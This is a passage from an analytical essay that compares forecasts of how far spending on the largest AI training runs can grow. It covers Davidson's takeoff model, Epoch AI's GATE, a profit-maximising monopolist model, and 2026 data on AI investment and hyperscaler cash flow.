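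AI appears less capable when measured on work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI and Google data on how well AI handles their employees' tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing a gap of that size would take about a year and a half even at the growth rate METR measured, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. Models would therefore probably still be well short of reliable month-long work inside these companies in 2028, and slower compute growth could delay that milestone by years.

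## Models in which spending depends on what AI earns

Cotra suggested setting a spending ceiling by estimating what a transformative model would earn and then working out what a rational company would spend to get it. Unlike the limits on power, chips or construction, this ceiling depends on whether a larger training run would pay for itself. Later modellers have tried versions of this approach, with different assumptions about who makes the spending decision and how much they know.

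### Davidson's trigger

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, wanted to know how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. The answer depends on how fast training runs grow, so the model needs a rule for spending. It splits the cost of the largest run in two:

spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × the run's share of the world's compute

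Both parts speed up when important companies and governments "wake up" to what AI could earn. In the model, this happens once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. The simulation therefore determines the wake-up date, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports as a probability distribution. Davidson values the automation of 20% of tasks at about $10 trillion a year, so automating 6% would be worth around $3 trillion a year.

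| | Growth after the wake-up | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 1.25 times a year | 10% of world output |
| Largest run's share of the world's compute | 2 to 3 times a year | 10% |
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6 to 3.7 times a year, then 1.25 | 1% of world output |

The second row gives a range because the sources are inconsistent. Davidson's summary has the share tripling each year but gives a continuous growth rate of 72%, which would only double it. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* has the same inconsistency, with a rate of 75% in its overview and 110% in its detailed argument.

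Davidson assumed that after the wake-up, factory capacity would limit world spending on compute more than willingness to pay would. The 1.25 therefore comes from evidence on how fast an industry can expand. The estimates were 15–30% a year from the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, 20–30% from munitions production in the Second World War, and 10–25% from the time it takes to build a chip factory. The midpoints average 22%, as a continuous rate. The report calls such figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

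The upper bound on world spending starts from wages, which make up about 60% of world output. If AI did most of the work that people do now, the economy might pay a similar share for the chips to run it. Davidson reduced this to 10% to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI labour would be cheaper. One run might use 10% of a year's compute, for instance by taking 30% of the world's chips for four months. Multiplying the two gives 1% of world output, about $1 trillion and roughly four times Cotra's ceiling. (A few passages in the report still use an older bound of 30%, which would allow 3% of world output for one run.)

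Spending takes a long time to reach this bound. Davidson expected the largest run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, with room for roughly a tenfold rise in its share of the world's compute. Suppose the wake-up comes that year and world output grows by 3% a year. The higher share takes the cost to $40 billion, and growth in world spending has to supply the rest:

t = ln($1,440 billion ÷ $40 billion) ÷ (0.22 − 0.03) ≈ 19 years

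The largest run would then reach the bound around 2049, whether its share had doubled or tripled each year. In most of the simulations, AI can perform every cognitive task before spending reaches the bound. Davidson estimates that automating half of all tasks would multiply world output by between 2 and 8, which would raise a ceiling of 1% of that output by the same factor.

The trigger therefore matters more than the ceiling in this model, and investors don't seem to have waited for it. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, which is already near the top of Davidson's range for the years after the wake-up. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is a small fraction of $3 trillion, although the trigger depends on what AI could do, not on its sales so far. World investment in AI computing has also grown much faster than 1.25 times a year, from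 roughly $200 billion in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, to close to $1 trillion in 2026. Some of that growth came from chip factories switching from other products to AI chips, which Davidson had noted could not continue forever.

The larger weakness is that spending in the model doesn't depend on profit. Davidson mentions reinvested revenue and outside investors as sources of money but doesn't model either in detail. If competition forced AI companies to sell their products at little more than cost, they would struggle to raise money for larger training runs, but spending in the model would grow just as fast.

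### An economy that chooses its own investment

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), an imaginary planner determines spending instead of a trigger. The planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research into better chips and algorithms so as to give a typical household the most satisfaction over time, with later consumption counting for less. More compute lets AI perform more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

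The planner has no spending ceiling except world output itself. What holds investment back is mostly the cost of expanding quickly. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives a formula for this adjustment cost, which one can rearrange to show the price of new compute relative to its normal price:

relative price = [(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ·a·x)

Here x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The default values are a = 2 years and χ = 4.

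| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Relative price |
|---|---|
| 30% (enough to replace chips that fail) | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

At high rates of expansion, the planner has to spend almost 16 times as much to expand twice as fast. The default values seem to make spending rise too steeply. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and at that pace the formula gives a price about 21 times normal. Nvidia's customers pay high prices, but far less than that.

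Research spending also has diminishing returns in GATE. The rate at which chips improve depends on research spending raised to the power 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Progress also slows along a Gompertz curve as chips approach a physical limit, which Epoch AI sets at 100,000 times 2025's computation per dollar. If research otherwise kept chips improving at the initial 27.5% a year, the limit would reduce the gain over 20 years from about 250-fold to 80-fold. GATE also caps compute based on how much heat computers can release without damaging the environment, but this cap is ten orders of magnitude above the initial compute, so it has no effect for a long time.

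### Why GATE invests so much

With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Investment in the supply of compute may exceed 10% of world output. Epoch AI described this as about 50 times the level of investment at the time, and it is still more than ten times the 2026 level.

Most of this money is spent long before AI earns anything. The default settings require about 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP to automate everything, counting better algorithms as extra computation. Automation doesn't start to rise until computation is within about 5.9 orders of magnitude of that total. Running models for longer can make up for some of the shortfall in training, but the largest training run still has to grow about 230-fold from its 2025 level before AI takes over any more tasks.

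GATE's planner knows how AI will affect the economy and expects consumption to much more than double, so it has good reason to give up some consumption now to invest in AI. Suppose satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics. Giving up a fifth of consumption for one year then lowers satisfaction by 0.22 units, while doubling consumption one year sooner raises it by 0.69. Ignoring discounting, the planner should be willing to give up a fifth of consumption for three years to bring a doubling forward by one year.

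GATE's default settings assume that investors know in advance that AI will eventually perform every task and how much compute each step will take. Real investors are not certain of either. Epoch AI calls the immediate jump to 20% unrealistic and links it to another assumption, that AI systems without bodies can fully replace human workers, although many jobs would also need robots.

The planner also counts benefits that no company could collect. If a developer's research helps its competitors, or its products save customers more than they cost, GATE treats the whole gain as a return on investment. According to the technical paper, the model leaves out market structure and strategic behaviour, so it can't show how companies would respond to each other.

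Epoch AI provides optional settings for two of these problems. One makes investors unsure how many tasks AI can perform. In Epoch AI's example, they begin with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at four fifths and a 20% chance that it reaches all of them. They revise these beliefs as automation passes each level. The uncertainty reduces investment, but the most optimistic possibility always turns out to be true in the simulation. Investors can therefore be too cautious but never too optimistic, so no investment boom ends because AI automates less than they expected.

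The other setting accounts for research benefits that leak to competitors by dividing research spending by a factor, such as 5, before calculating the return. The printed formula for the return on an extra dollar of chip research omits one division by 5, so the setting raises the return fourfold when it should lower it. With that division restored, the setting lowers the return by only 20%, which is a small correction for a planner who is overspending by a factor of ten or more.

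Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought he disagreed with its modelling choices. He couldn't tell how it accounted for increasingly capable AI speeding up research, which could make early investment even more valuable. Epoch AI recommends using GATE for the general pattern rather than precise numbers. The pattern is still useful because it shows investing heavily ahead of revenue can be rational if the eventual gains are large and likely enough.

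### A monopolist's training budget

A company would stop much earlier than GATE's planner, because it cares only about the part of the gain it can charge for. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out what a profit-maximising company with no competitors would spend. The company chooses the number of parameters in its model (n), the number of tokens it trains on (d), and the number of tokens it sells to users (t).

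The quality of the model, q, depends on whichever of its two inputs is scarcer:

q = the smaller of a·n^α and b·d^β

The numbers a and b measure how well the company's algorithms use parameters and data. The exponent α determines how fast quality rises with model size. Studies of language models find similar values for α and β, and Hao and Merrill set both to 0.3. Doubling both the parameters and the data then raises quality by 23%.

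Customers pay more for a better model, and the price falls as the company sells more:

price per token = ω·f(q) − δ·t, where f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) ÷ γ

Here ω sets the general level of demand and δ the rate at which extra sales push the price down. The exponent γ determines how quickly willingness to pay levels off as quality improves. Hao and Merrill derive γ by assuming that each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their purposes, so γ describes how customers' quality thresholds are spread out. At γ = −1, the thresholds are evenly spread and willingness to pay rises linearly with quality. At γ = 0, f(q) becomes ln q, and each doubling of quality adds the same amount to willingness to pay. If γ is positive, willingness to pay has an upper limit. Hao and Merrill take γ = −1 as the most generous case.

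Costs come from training and from serving users, with E as the number of FLOP a dollar buys:

cost = (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

For a given model, profit is highest when the company sells [ω·f(q) − 2n/E] ÷ 2δ tokens. It also never pays to have more parameters than the data can support, or the reverse, so with α = β the company uses a fixed number of tokens per parameter, ρ. That leaves only the size of the model to choose:

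profit = [ω·f(q) − 2n/E]² ÷ 4δ − 6ρn² ÷ E

Hao and Merrill's main result is that the most profitable training expenditure grows no faster than

E^[(1 − αγ) ÷ (1 + αγ)]

With α = 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or 1.86, at γ = −1 (the generous case) and 1 at γ = 0. If a dollar buys ten times as much computation, training expenditure can therefore rise up to 72-fold at γ = −1 and tenfold at γ = 0. Cheaper computation allows a bigger budget because it makes a better model possible, which brings in more revenue.

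This is a loose upper bound. Once computation is cheap enough for serving costs to be small, revenue at negative γ grows as n^(−2αγ) and training cost as n² ÷ E. Profit is highest where one more parameter adds equally to both, so training expenditure grows as E^[−αγ ÷ (1 + αγ)]. At γ = −1 the exponent is 0.43, so a tenfold improvement in hardware raises the budget only 2.7-fold. At γ = 0 the budget grows only with the logarithm of quality, which is hardly at all. Hao and Merrill expect that their bound could be tightened, perhaps to below linear growth. Their printed proof fails for negative γ because it drops the term that limits the size of the model, but the direct solution still satisfies the bound.

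If the company runs out of data, better chips reduce its training budget. With a fixed amount of text, D, the best model size is also fixed, and training spending is proportional to D² ÷ E. The largest run that the text on the public web would support, 7.5×10²⁸ FLOP, would cost $75 billion at Grok 4's price of computation. If hardware improved by a factor of 1.37 a year, the same run would cost about $16 billion after five years.

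### Comparing the bound with actual growth

Hao and Merrill tested whether current spending makes sense using three annual growth factors from Epoch AI's dashboard in May 2026: 5 for training compute, 1.37 for hardware efficiency and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They calculated that the most profitable training expenditure could grow by a factor of at most 7.59 a year at γ = −1 and 4.11 at γ = 0. (With α = 0.3, their formula gives 8.6 rather than 7.59.) The observed growth factor of 5 falls between these bounds and matches the bound at γ ≈ −0.77. They concluded that current growth is profitable only if willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

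The comparison mixes units, because the bounds are on growth in dollar spending, while the 5 is growth in compute, measured in FLOP. Dividing 5 by 1.37, the yearly factor for cheaper hardware, gives spending growth of 3.65 times a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 3.5. This is below 4.11, the bound at γ = 0, so on Hao and Merrill's own numbers current spending growth doesn't exceed that bound. With 3.65 in place of 5, the formula that gave −0.77 gives −0.62.

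A second problem works in the opposite direction and is larger. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for the same performance falls to a third. In the model, the compute needed for a given quality is proportional to (ab)^(−1/α), so the product ab has to grow by a factor of only 3^0.3, or 1.39, a year. Hao and Merrill assume it triples each year, which would cut the compute requirement 39-fold annually.

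| Growth in the most profitable training expenditure, times a year | γ = −1 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, Hao and Merrill's algorithmic progress | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Direct solution, same inputs | 5.5 | Close to 1 |
| Upper bound, corrected algorithmic progress | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Direct solution, corrected algorithmic progress | 1.8 | Close to 1 |

With both corrections, spending growth of 3.65 exceeds the bound even in the most generous case. The direct solution reaches 3.65 only at γ ≈ −1.6, where willingness to pay rises faster than quality. Hao and Merrill call such an assumption unconventional but think it might suit someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative.

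The calculation holds the market fixed, but the real market has been gaining customers rapidly, so the result isn't enough to conclude that developers are overspending. A larger market lowers δ, because the company can sell more tokens before the price falls. At γ = −1, market growth of 62% a year would be enough to make current spending growth profitable. At γ = 0, the market would have to grow about as fast as spending. Estimating γ from the trend in training costs therefore requires separate evidence on how fast demand is growing for models of a given quality.

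### A ceiling from revenue

The direct solution also gives a simple spending rule. At the most profitable size, with γ negative and serving costs small,

training expenditure = −αγ × revenue from the model

The share is 30% at γ = −1 and 23% at γ = −0.77. At the higher share, a $200 billion run would have to bring in about $670 billion, and a $1 trillion run about $3.3 trillion. This is stricter than breaking even, because the company stops adding training spending when the last dollar earns back only a dollar, and by then the run as a whole is very profitable.

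Under the rule, the dispute over GDP shares becomes one about how much of AI's value a developer can collect. Davidson puts the value of automating 20% of cognitive tasks at $10 trillion a year. A monopolist that collected half of that from one model in a year could justify a $1.5 trillion training run, more than Davidson's ceiling. If it collected 5%, the limit would be $150 billion, below Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP.

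Competition changes how much a company can justify spending on a training run, though Hao and Merrill leave it for future work. If four companies have an equal chance of winning a market that will yield $400 billion in profit before training costs, none should pay more than $100 billion for its chance. The limit on a single run is then a quarter of what a monopolist could pay, even though the four together might spend the whole $400 billion. But competition can also raise the limit on a single run. A monopolist that already has a good model gains only the extra profit from a better one, while a company with rivals may lose most of its customers if it falls behind, so it could rationally pay for a run that adds nothing to its present profit.

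In Hao and Merrill's model, the company pays for training and collects the revenue in the same period, whereas real developers train first and rely on investors in the meantime. Suppose a model earns its revenue in the year after its training, and the company expects revenue to triple. Spending 30% of next year's revenue then means spending 90% of this year's. If the company came to expect growth of only 20%, the same rule would allow 36% of this year's revenue, a 60% cut in spending with no fall in sales. A ceiling that depends on expected revenue can therefore drop and bring spending down with it, whereas hard caps, logistic curves and Gompertz curves all assume that spending stays near its ceiling once it gets there.

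## AI investment in 2026 measured against the ceilings

Worldwide investment in AI will reach about $1 trillion in 2026, including about $581 billion in the United States, or 1.8% of US GDP, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (August 2026). The US share of GDP is above the 1% ceiling in Cotra's model, but that ceiling applies to the compute for a single training run. The largest run of 2026 probably costs around $2 billion, less than a hundredth of the ceiling.

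### How Goldman Sachs counts AI investment

The usual measure of AI investment is the capital expenditure of the "hyperscalers", the American companies with the largest data-centre businesses. In August, analysts expected it to total $794 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs' economists started from that figure and corrected it in several ways:

- They subtracted what each hyperscaler spent in 2022, because nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI.
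- They added other listed companies with a stake in AI, including foreign ones, again counting only spending above the 2022 level.
- They added important private companies, using press reports, and counted all of their capital expenditure as AI investment.
- They left out financial leases where they could, since another company may already have counted the same hardware when it bought it.
- They used the locations of announced projects to divide the total between the US and the rest of the world.

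The usual figure is about $200 billion below the corrected world total and about $200 billion above the corrected US total. The weakest assumption is probably the 2022 baseline, because it means that any later growth in a hyperscaler's other spending, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, is counted as AI investment. Two cross-checks, one based on the profits of companies exposed to the AI boom and the other on government and trade statistics, also gave about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the US.

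Epoch AI's figure of 3% is higher than the 1.8% because it divides worldwide investment by US GDP. By the same measure, Goldman Sachs' world total would be about 3.1%.

| AI investment | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the US, as a share of US GDP | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Worldwide, as a share of world output | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

If the US economy grows by 5% a year before inflation, these shares imply that American AI investment will grow by 46% in 2027 and 18% in 2028. The slowdown may come later. Goldman Sachs' own strategists think analysts' forecasts for 2027 are too low. In a June commentary on Advisor Perspectives, the asset manager AllianceBernstein notes that capital expenditure plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by the end of October, five companies alone planned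 to spend up to $828 billion in 2026.

### From $1 trillion to a single training run

OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but not all were installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six, so OpenAI used 11–15% of the running total. The five best-supplied developers together used about 6.1 million, or 38–51% of it.

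OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget and 5% of the industry's $1 trillion total. Attributing 11–15% of that total to OpenAI would be a mistake, because it rents nearly all its chips, and a year's rent is much less than the price of a data centre that will operate for many years. Some of the money invested in 2026 also pays for sites that won't open until later.

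In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving its users. The same split in 2026 would leave $25 billion for research and development. In 2024, final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, as Denain and Wu calculated. GPT-4.5, at around $400 million, accounted for about 80% of that. Applying both shares to 2026 gives:

| | Amount | Share of US GDP |
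|---|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide | $1 trillion | 3.1% |
| OpenAI's compute | $50 billion | 0.15% |
| Research and development compute | $25 billion | 0.08% |
| Final runs of all released models | $2.4 billion | 0.007% |
| Largest run | $1.9 billion | 0.006% |

The share of research compute that goes to final runs is the least certain part of this estimate. The highest of Denain and Wu's three estimates is 22.6%, for MiniMax, and it depends heavily on one video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. If final runs use 9.6–22.6% of research compute and the largest run uses 50–80% of that, the largest run costs between $1.2 billion and $4.5 billion. As a check, increasing Grok 4's $490 million cost for one year at Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5 times a year gives $1.7 billion for mid-2026. Nobody outside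 the companies has confirmed a run of that size.

The next table compares these estimates with the ceilings from earlier models, using the US GDP of $32 trillion and world output of $111 trillion that Goldman Sachs' percentages imply.

| Ceiling | Applies to | Ceiling in 2026 dollars | Multiple of 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 1% of US GDP | Largest run | $320 billion | 170 |
| Direct Approach, central value | Largest run | $155 billion | 80 |
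| Direct Approach, bottom of 80% interval | Largest run | $15 billion | 8 |
| Davidson, 1% of world output | Largest run | $1.1 trillion | 580 |
| Davidson, 10% of world output | World spending on compute | $11 trillion | 11 |

Even if OpenAI spent its whole $50 billion on one run, the cost would be less than a sixth of Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP. If the cost of the largest run kept its present ratio to the industry's investment, that investment would have to reach about $170 trillion a year, more than the whole world produces, before a run reached the ceiling. A run can get near the ceiling only if developers devote a much larger share of the industry's computing power to a single model.

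Under Davidson's two ceilings, world spending can grow 11-fold and spending on the largest run can grow 580-fold. The largest run has more room to grow because Davidson let one run use 10% of the world's compute, and the largest run now costs about 0.2% of what the industry invests. The run's cost and the industry's investment aren't strictly comparable, since the first is the cost of using chips and the second is mostly the cost of buying them, but no plausible correction would raise 0.2% to 10%.

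Carey's 2018 limit of $20 billion for a company's spending on one experiment has held up less well than Cotra's. OpenAI, which was a small nonprofit in 2018, now probably spends more than that each year on research compute alone.

### Railways, electricity and the internet

If the industry's investment has a natural limit, that limit will eventually constrain spending on the largest training run too. Goldman Sachs says its projection of 2.8% of US GDP in 2028 is consistent with earlier "general-purpose technology buildouts", in which investment peaked at 2–5% of GDP. It doesn't name those technologies or explain how it measured the peaks.

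A chart by Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, names three American booms and gives lower figures:

| Boom | Peak investment as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Electrification | 0.5% |
| Internet and telecommunications | 1.1% |
| Railways | 2.2% |
| AI | 3.6% |

Only the railways reach the bottom of Goldman Sachs' range. The two sets of peaks probably differ because they include different things. For instance, investment in telephone and internet networks in the 1990s was much smaller than business investment in all computers, software and networks. Goldman Sachs also refers to "investment impulses", which may mean the increase over the pre-boom level. Its AI estimates do this for the hyperscalers, counting only spending above the 2022 level.

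The 3.6% for AI is twice Goldman Sachs' 1.8%, so it probably includes investment outside the US. That would make the comparison with railways unfair, because the railway investment was domestic, while American companies and their competitors build data centres around the world. By Goldman Sachs' domestic figures, AI investment is still below the railway peak in 2026 and passes it in 2027.

These precedents are weak evidence for a ceiling. The peaks range from 0.5% to 5%, and AI has already passed those for electrification and telecommunications. The booms also ended for different reasons. A railway network becomes less profitable to extend once the busiest routes have tracks, whereas demand for AI could keep growing if models learn to do more kinds of work. Davidson derived a much higher limit, 10% of world output, from the world's wage bill, and no earlier technology could have replaced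 that much labour.

The limit for AI investment may be lower than for railways because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while railway tracks last for decades. A country that invested 2% of GDP in railways for ten years still had most of the track at the end. An AI company that invests at a steady rate soon spends much of its budget replacing old chips, so investors have to keep spending a high share of GDP just to maintain the same stock, and they need their returns sooner.

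If the peak of 5% of GDP is taken at face value, investment could still reach it soon. Epoch AI finds that hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, American AI investment would rise from 1.8% to 5% of GDP in a little over two years. That 2.8-fold increase in share would by itself raise the cost of the largest training run from about $2 billion to only about $5 billion. Most further growth would have to come from devoting a larger share of compute to a single run.

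### Alphabet and Meta run out of spare cash

The accounts of the companies that build the data centres show more directly what they can afford. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow, or sell shares. Alphabet and Meta, which have long been among the world's most reliable generators of spare cash, both had negative free cash flow between July and September 2026.

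| July to September 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion, up 25% | $64.6 billion, up 26% |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion, up 114% | $34.9 billion, up 80% |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Free cash flow a year earlier | $24.5 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Planned capital expenditure for 2026 | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion |

Part of Alphabet's shortfall is due to timing. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that $17.4 billion went into items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and tax payments. Inventory has grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025, and Alphabet has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips. Without these items, the business would have generated almost $60 billion in cash, and free cash flow would have been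 positive.

Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion between October and December to meet its plan for 2026. It expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Cash from the business was 13% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year before. If that cash keeps growing at the same rate, it will come to about $210 billion in 2027, and Alphabet will need another $90 billion from other sources.

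Alphabet has already started raising outside money. In June it announced a sale of $84.8 billion of new shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Between July and September it borrowed $28.7 billion and bought back none of its own stock. Ifeng (2026) reports in *Alphabet财报* that the company's long-term debt rose by about 479% in a year.

Meta is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, according to Meta's results (2026), and over $82 billion in cash and securities in October. It is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) describes a filing in which Meta discusses a possible need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

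Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to future spending that includes $1.3 trillion for leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion for other orders, according to a Bloomberg count summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. The total is nearly four times what the five companies plan to spend in 2026, but it isn't an annual figure. Some leases run for 30 years, and $1.3 trillion spread over 15 to 30 years would be $43–87 billion a year. The count also includes some spending unrelated to data centres and leaves out existing leases and debt, as IT之家 (2026) points out in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*.

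These commitments make a sudden fall in spending less likely in the next year or two, because companies would have to pay for much of the capacity anyway. They also make a later fall more painful, because a company whose revenue disappoints can't cancel a 30-year lease as easily as it can cancel plans for a new data centre.

### How much more investors will fund

One reason to think finance will soon limit growth is that some hyperscalers ran out of spare cash earlier than expected. In June, AllianceBernstein thought the hyperscalers' own cash might fall short after 2027. Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative that quarter, and Meta's turned negative the next. Further growth now depends on outside investors, some of whom seem reluctant. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its results, which Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, took as a sign of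 growing scepticism about data-centre spending. Alphabet lost more than $280 billion in market value within hours of reporting its results.

Lenders have become more careful too. Parekh's chart shows worldwide borrowing for AI falling from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals swing when a few companies sell very large bonds, so the 80% fall exaggerates the change. But Parekh also cites reports of trouble at Oracle, SoftBank and the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Oracle was the first big technology company whose AI spending turned its free cash flow negative. It expects positive free cash flow again in 2028, partly by getting suppliers to finance equipment and customers to pay in advance.

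People who expect revenue to keep raising the spending limit point to customer demand. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%. If its revenue doubled again at that margin, Alphabet's annual operating profit would rise by about $44 billion. Gerut quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who thinks Alphabet's difficulty is paying for the expansion, not finding customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

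This argument is partly circular, because AI developers are major customers of the cloud companies and partly pay them with investors' money. If investors stopped funding the developers, cloud revenue would fall too. The problem is smaller than it used to be, because the developers' own revenue could now cover roughly all of their compute, though not their staff and other costs as well. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and Anthropic's current rate of nearly $40 billion a year total about $90 billion, and the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July.

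Alphabet can also borrow much more than it already has. At an interest rate of 5%, another $90 billion of debt would cost $4.5 billion a year, about 3% of its current operating profit. Depreciation is a bigger expense. If the assets Alphabet buys with the $200 billion it invests in 2026 last six years on average, they will add $33 billion a year to costs, as much as the current annual depreciation on all its property and equipment. Revenue has to grow quickly to cover that, and it will have to cover even more after 2027.

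Growth in AI investment looks more likely to slow in 2027 than to stop. In *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), Melissa Otto of S&P Global puts technology companies' capital expenditure at $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, which is growth of 96% in 2026 and 52% in 2027. The strongest companies can raise the money for such an increase if they choose to, but the weaker ones will probably have to build less. AllianceBernstein projects nearly $1.6 trillion for five hyperscalers in 2030, which implies average growth of 20% a year from 2026. It adds that one technology company's chief executive has suggested $4 trillion.

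A tighter market might prolong the boom. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers the constraints "healthy" for the boom's durability. Slower building would give revenue time to catch up and reduce the risk of a sudden collapse. The industry would also reach a given level of investment later, so the argument gives little support to forecasts that recent growth rates will continue.

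The largest training run could keep growing even if limits on financing kept the industry's total spending flat. OpenAI's research compute budget for 2026 is about 13 times the estimated cost of its largest run, and its whole compute budget is about 26 times that cost. By moving compute from other uses, OpenAI could multiply spending on its largest run by 3.5 each year for two years within the research budget, or for two and a half years within the whole compute budget. In practice it would have to stop earlier, because a run that used the whole research budget would leave nothing for the experiments that make the run worth doing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, so a developer that moved chips from serving customers to training would also lose revenue when investors wanted more of it.

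## One baseline under different ceilings and curve shapes

Limits on money, electricity, construction speed and profits can each end the growth in training costs, and forecasters have used them to set very different kinds of ceilings. The table lists the main projections.

| Projection | What it limits | Growth before the limit | Curve | Ceiling | Reason for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
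| Carey, 2018 | Largest experiment | Compute tenfold a year | Hard cap | $20 billion for a company, $200 billion for a government | Company research budgets, Manhattan Project |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run | Cost 1.41 times a year | Close to logistic | 1% of US GDP | Manhattan and Apollo projects |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022 | Growth rate of compute | Compute 4 times a year | Gradual return to doubling every 20 months | None | Carey's $200 billion sets the reversion date |
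| Cottier for Epoch AI, 2023 | Largest run | Cost 3.1 or 1.6 times a year | Hard cap | $233 billion | Cotra's 1% of US GDP |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | Largest run | Cost 2.5 to 3.5 times a year | Bends later than a logistic | 0.14% of world output (0.0137–1.46%) | Tentative judgement |
| Davidson, 2023 | Largest run | Cost 2.6 to 3.7 times a year, then 1.25 | Hard cap | 1% of world output | World wage bill, share of chips in one run |
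| Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* | Largest run in 2030 | Compute 4 times a year | Hard cap | About 2×10²⁹ FLOP | Power and chips |
| Epoch AI's three scenarios, 2025 | Largest cluster | Cost 1.6, 2.3 or 3.2 times a year | Growth of 0%, 20% or 30% a year after 2030 | $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion in 2030 | Announced clusters, past trend, expected revenue, power |
| Epoch AI's national AI project | Yearly investment | None | Flat | $244 billion a year | Apollo's peak share of GDP |
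| Edelman and Ho, 2025 | One developer's stock of compute | 2.2 times a year at first | Growth keeps slowing | None | Longer lead times |
| GATE, 2025 | World investment in AI | Set by the model | Fast expansion raises prices | World output | Benefit to households |
| Hao and Merrill, 2026 | A monopolist's run | Set by the model | None fixed | Up to about 30% of the model's revenue | Profit |

The dollar ceilings don't all measure the same thing. The $1 trillion in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario is the price of a cluster, and a run on that cluster would cost less than Cottier's $233 billion. Measured by the cost of one run, the ceilings range from about $5 billion in Epoch AI's conservative scenario to about $1.1 trillion in Davidson's model.

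The ceilings are also less independent than they look. Carey and Cotra both relied on the Manhattan Project, Besiroglu and colleagues reused Carey's limit, and Cottier reused Cotra's. Epoch AI's national project uses the peak shares of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project (0.4%, or $122 billion a year today) and Apollo (0.8%, or $244 billion). Five of the twelve rows are based on the same one or two American projects, so the clustering around 1% of US GDP is weak evidence that 1% is right.

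### One run under three ceilings

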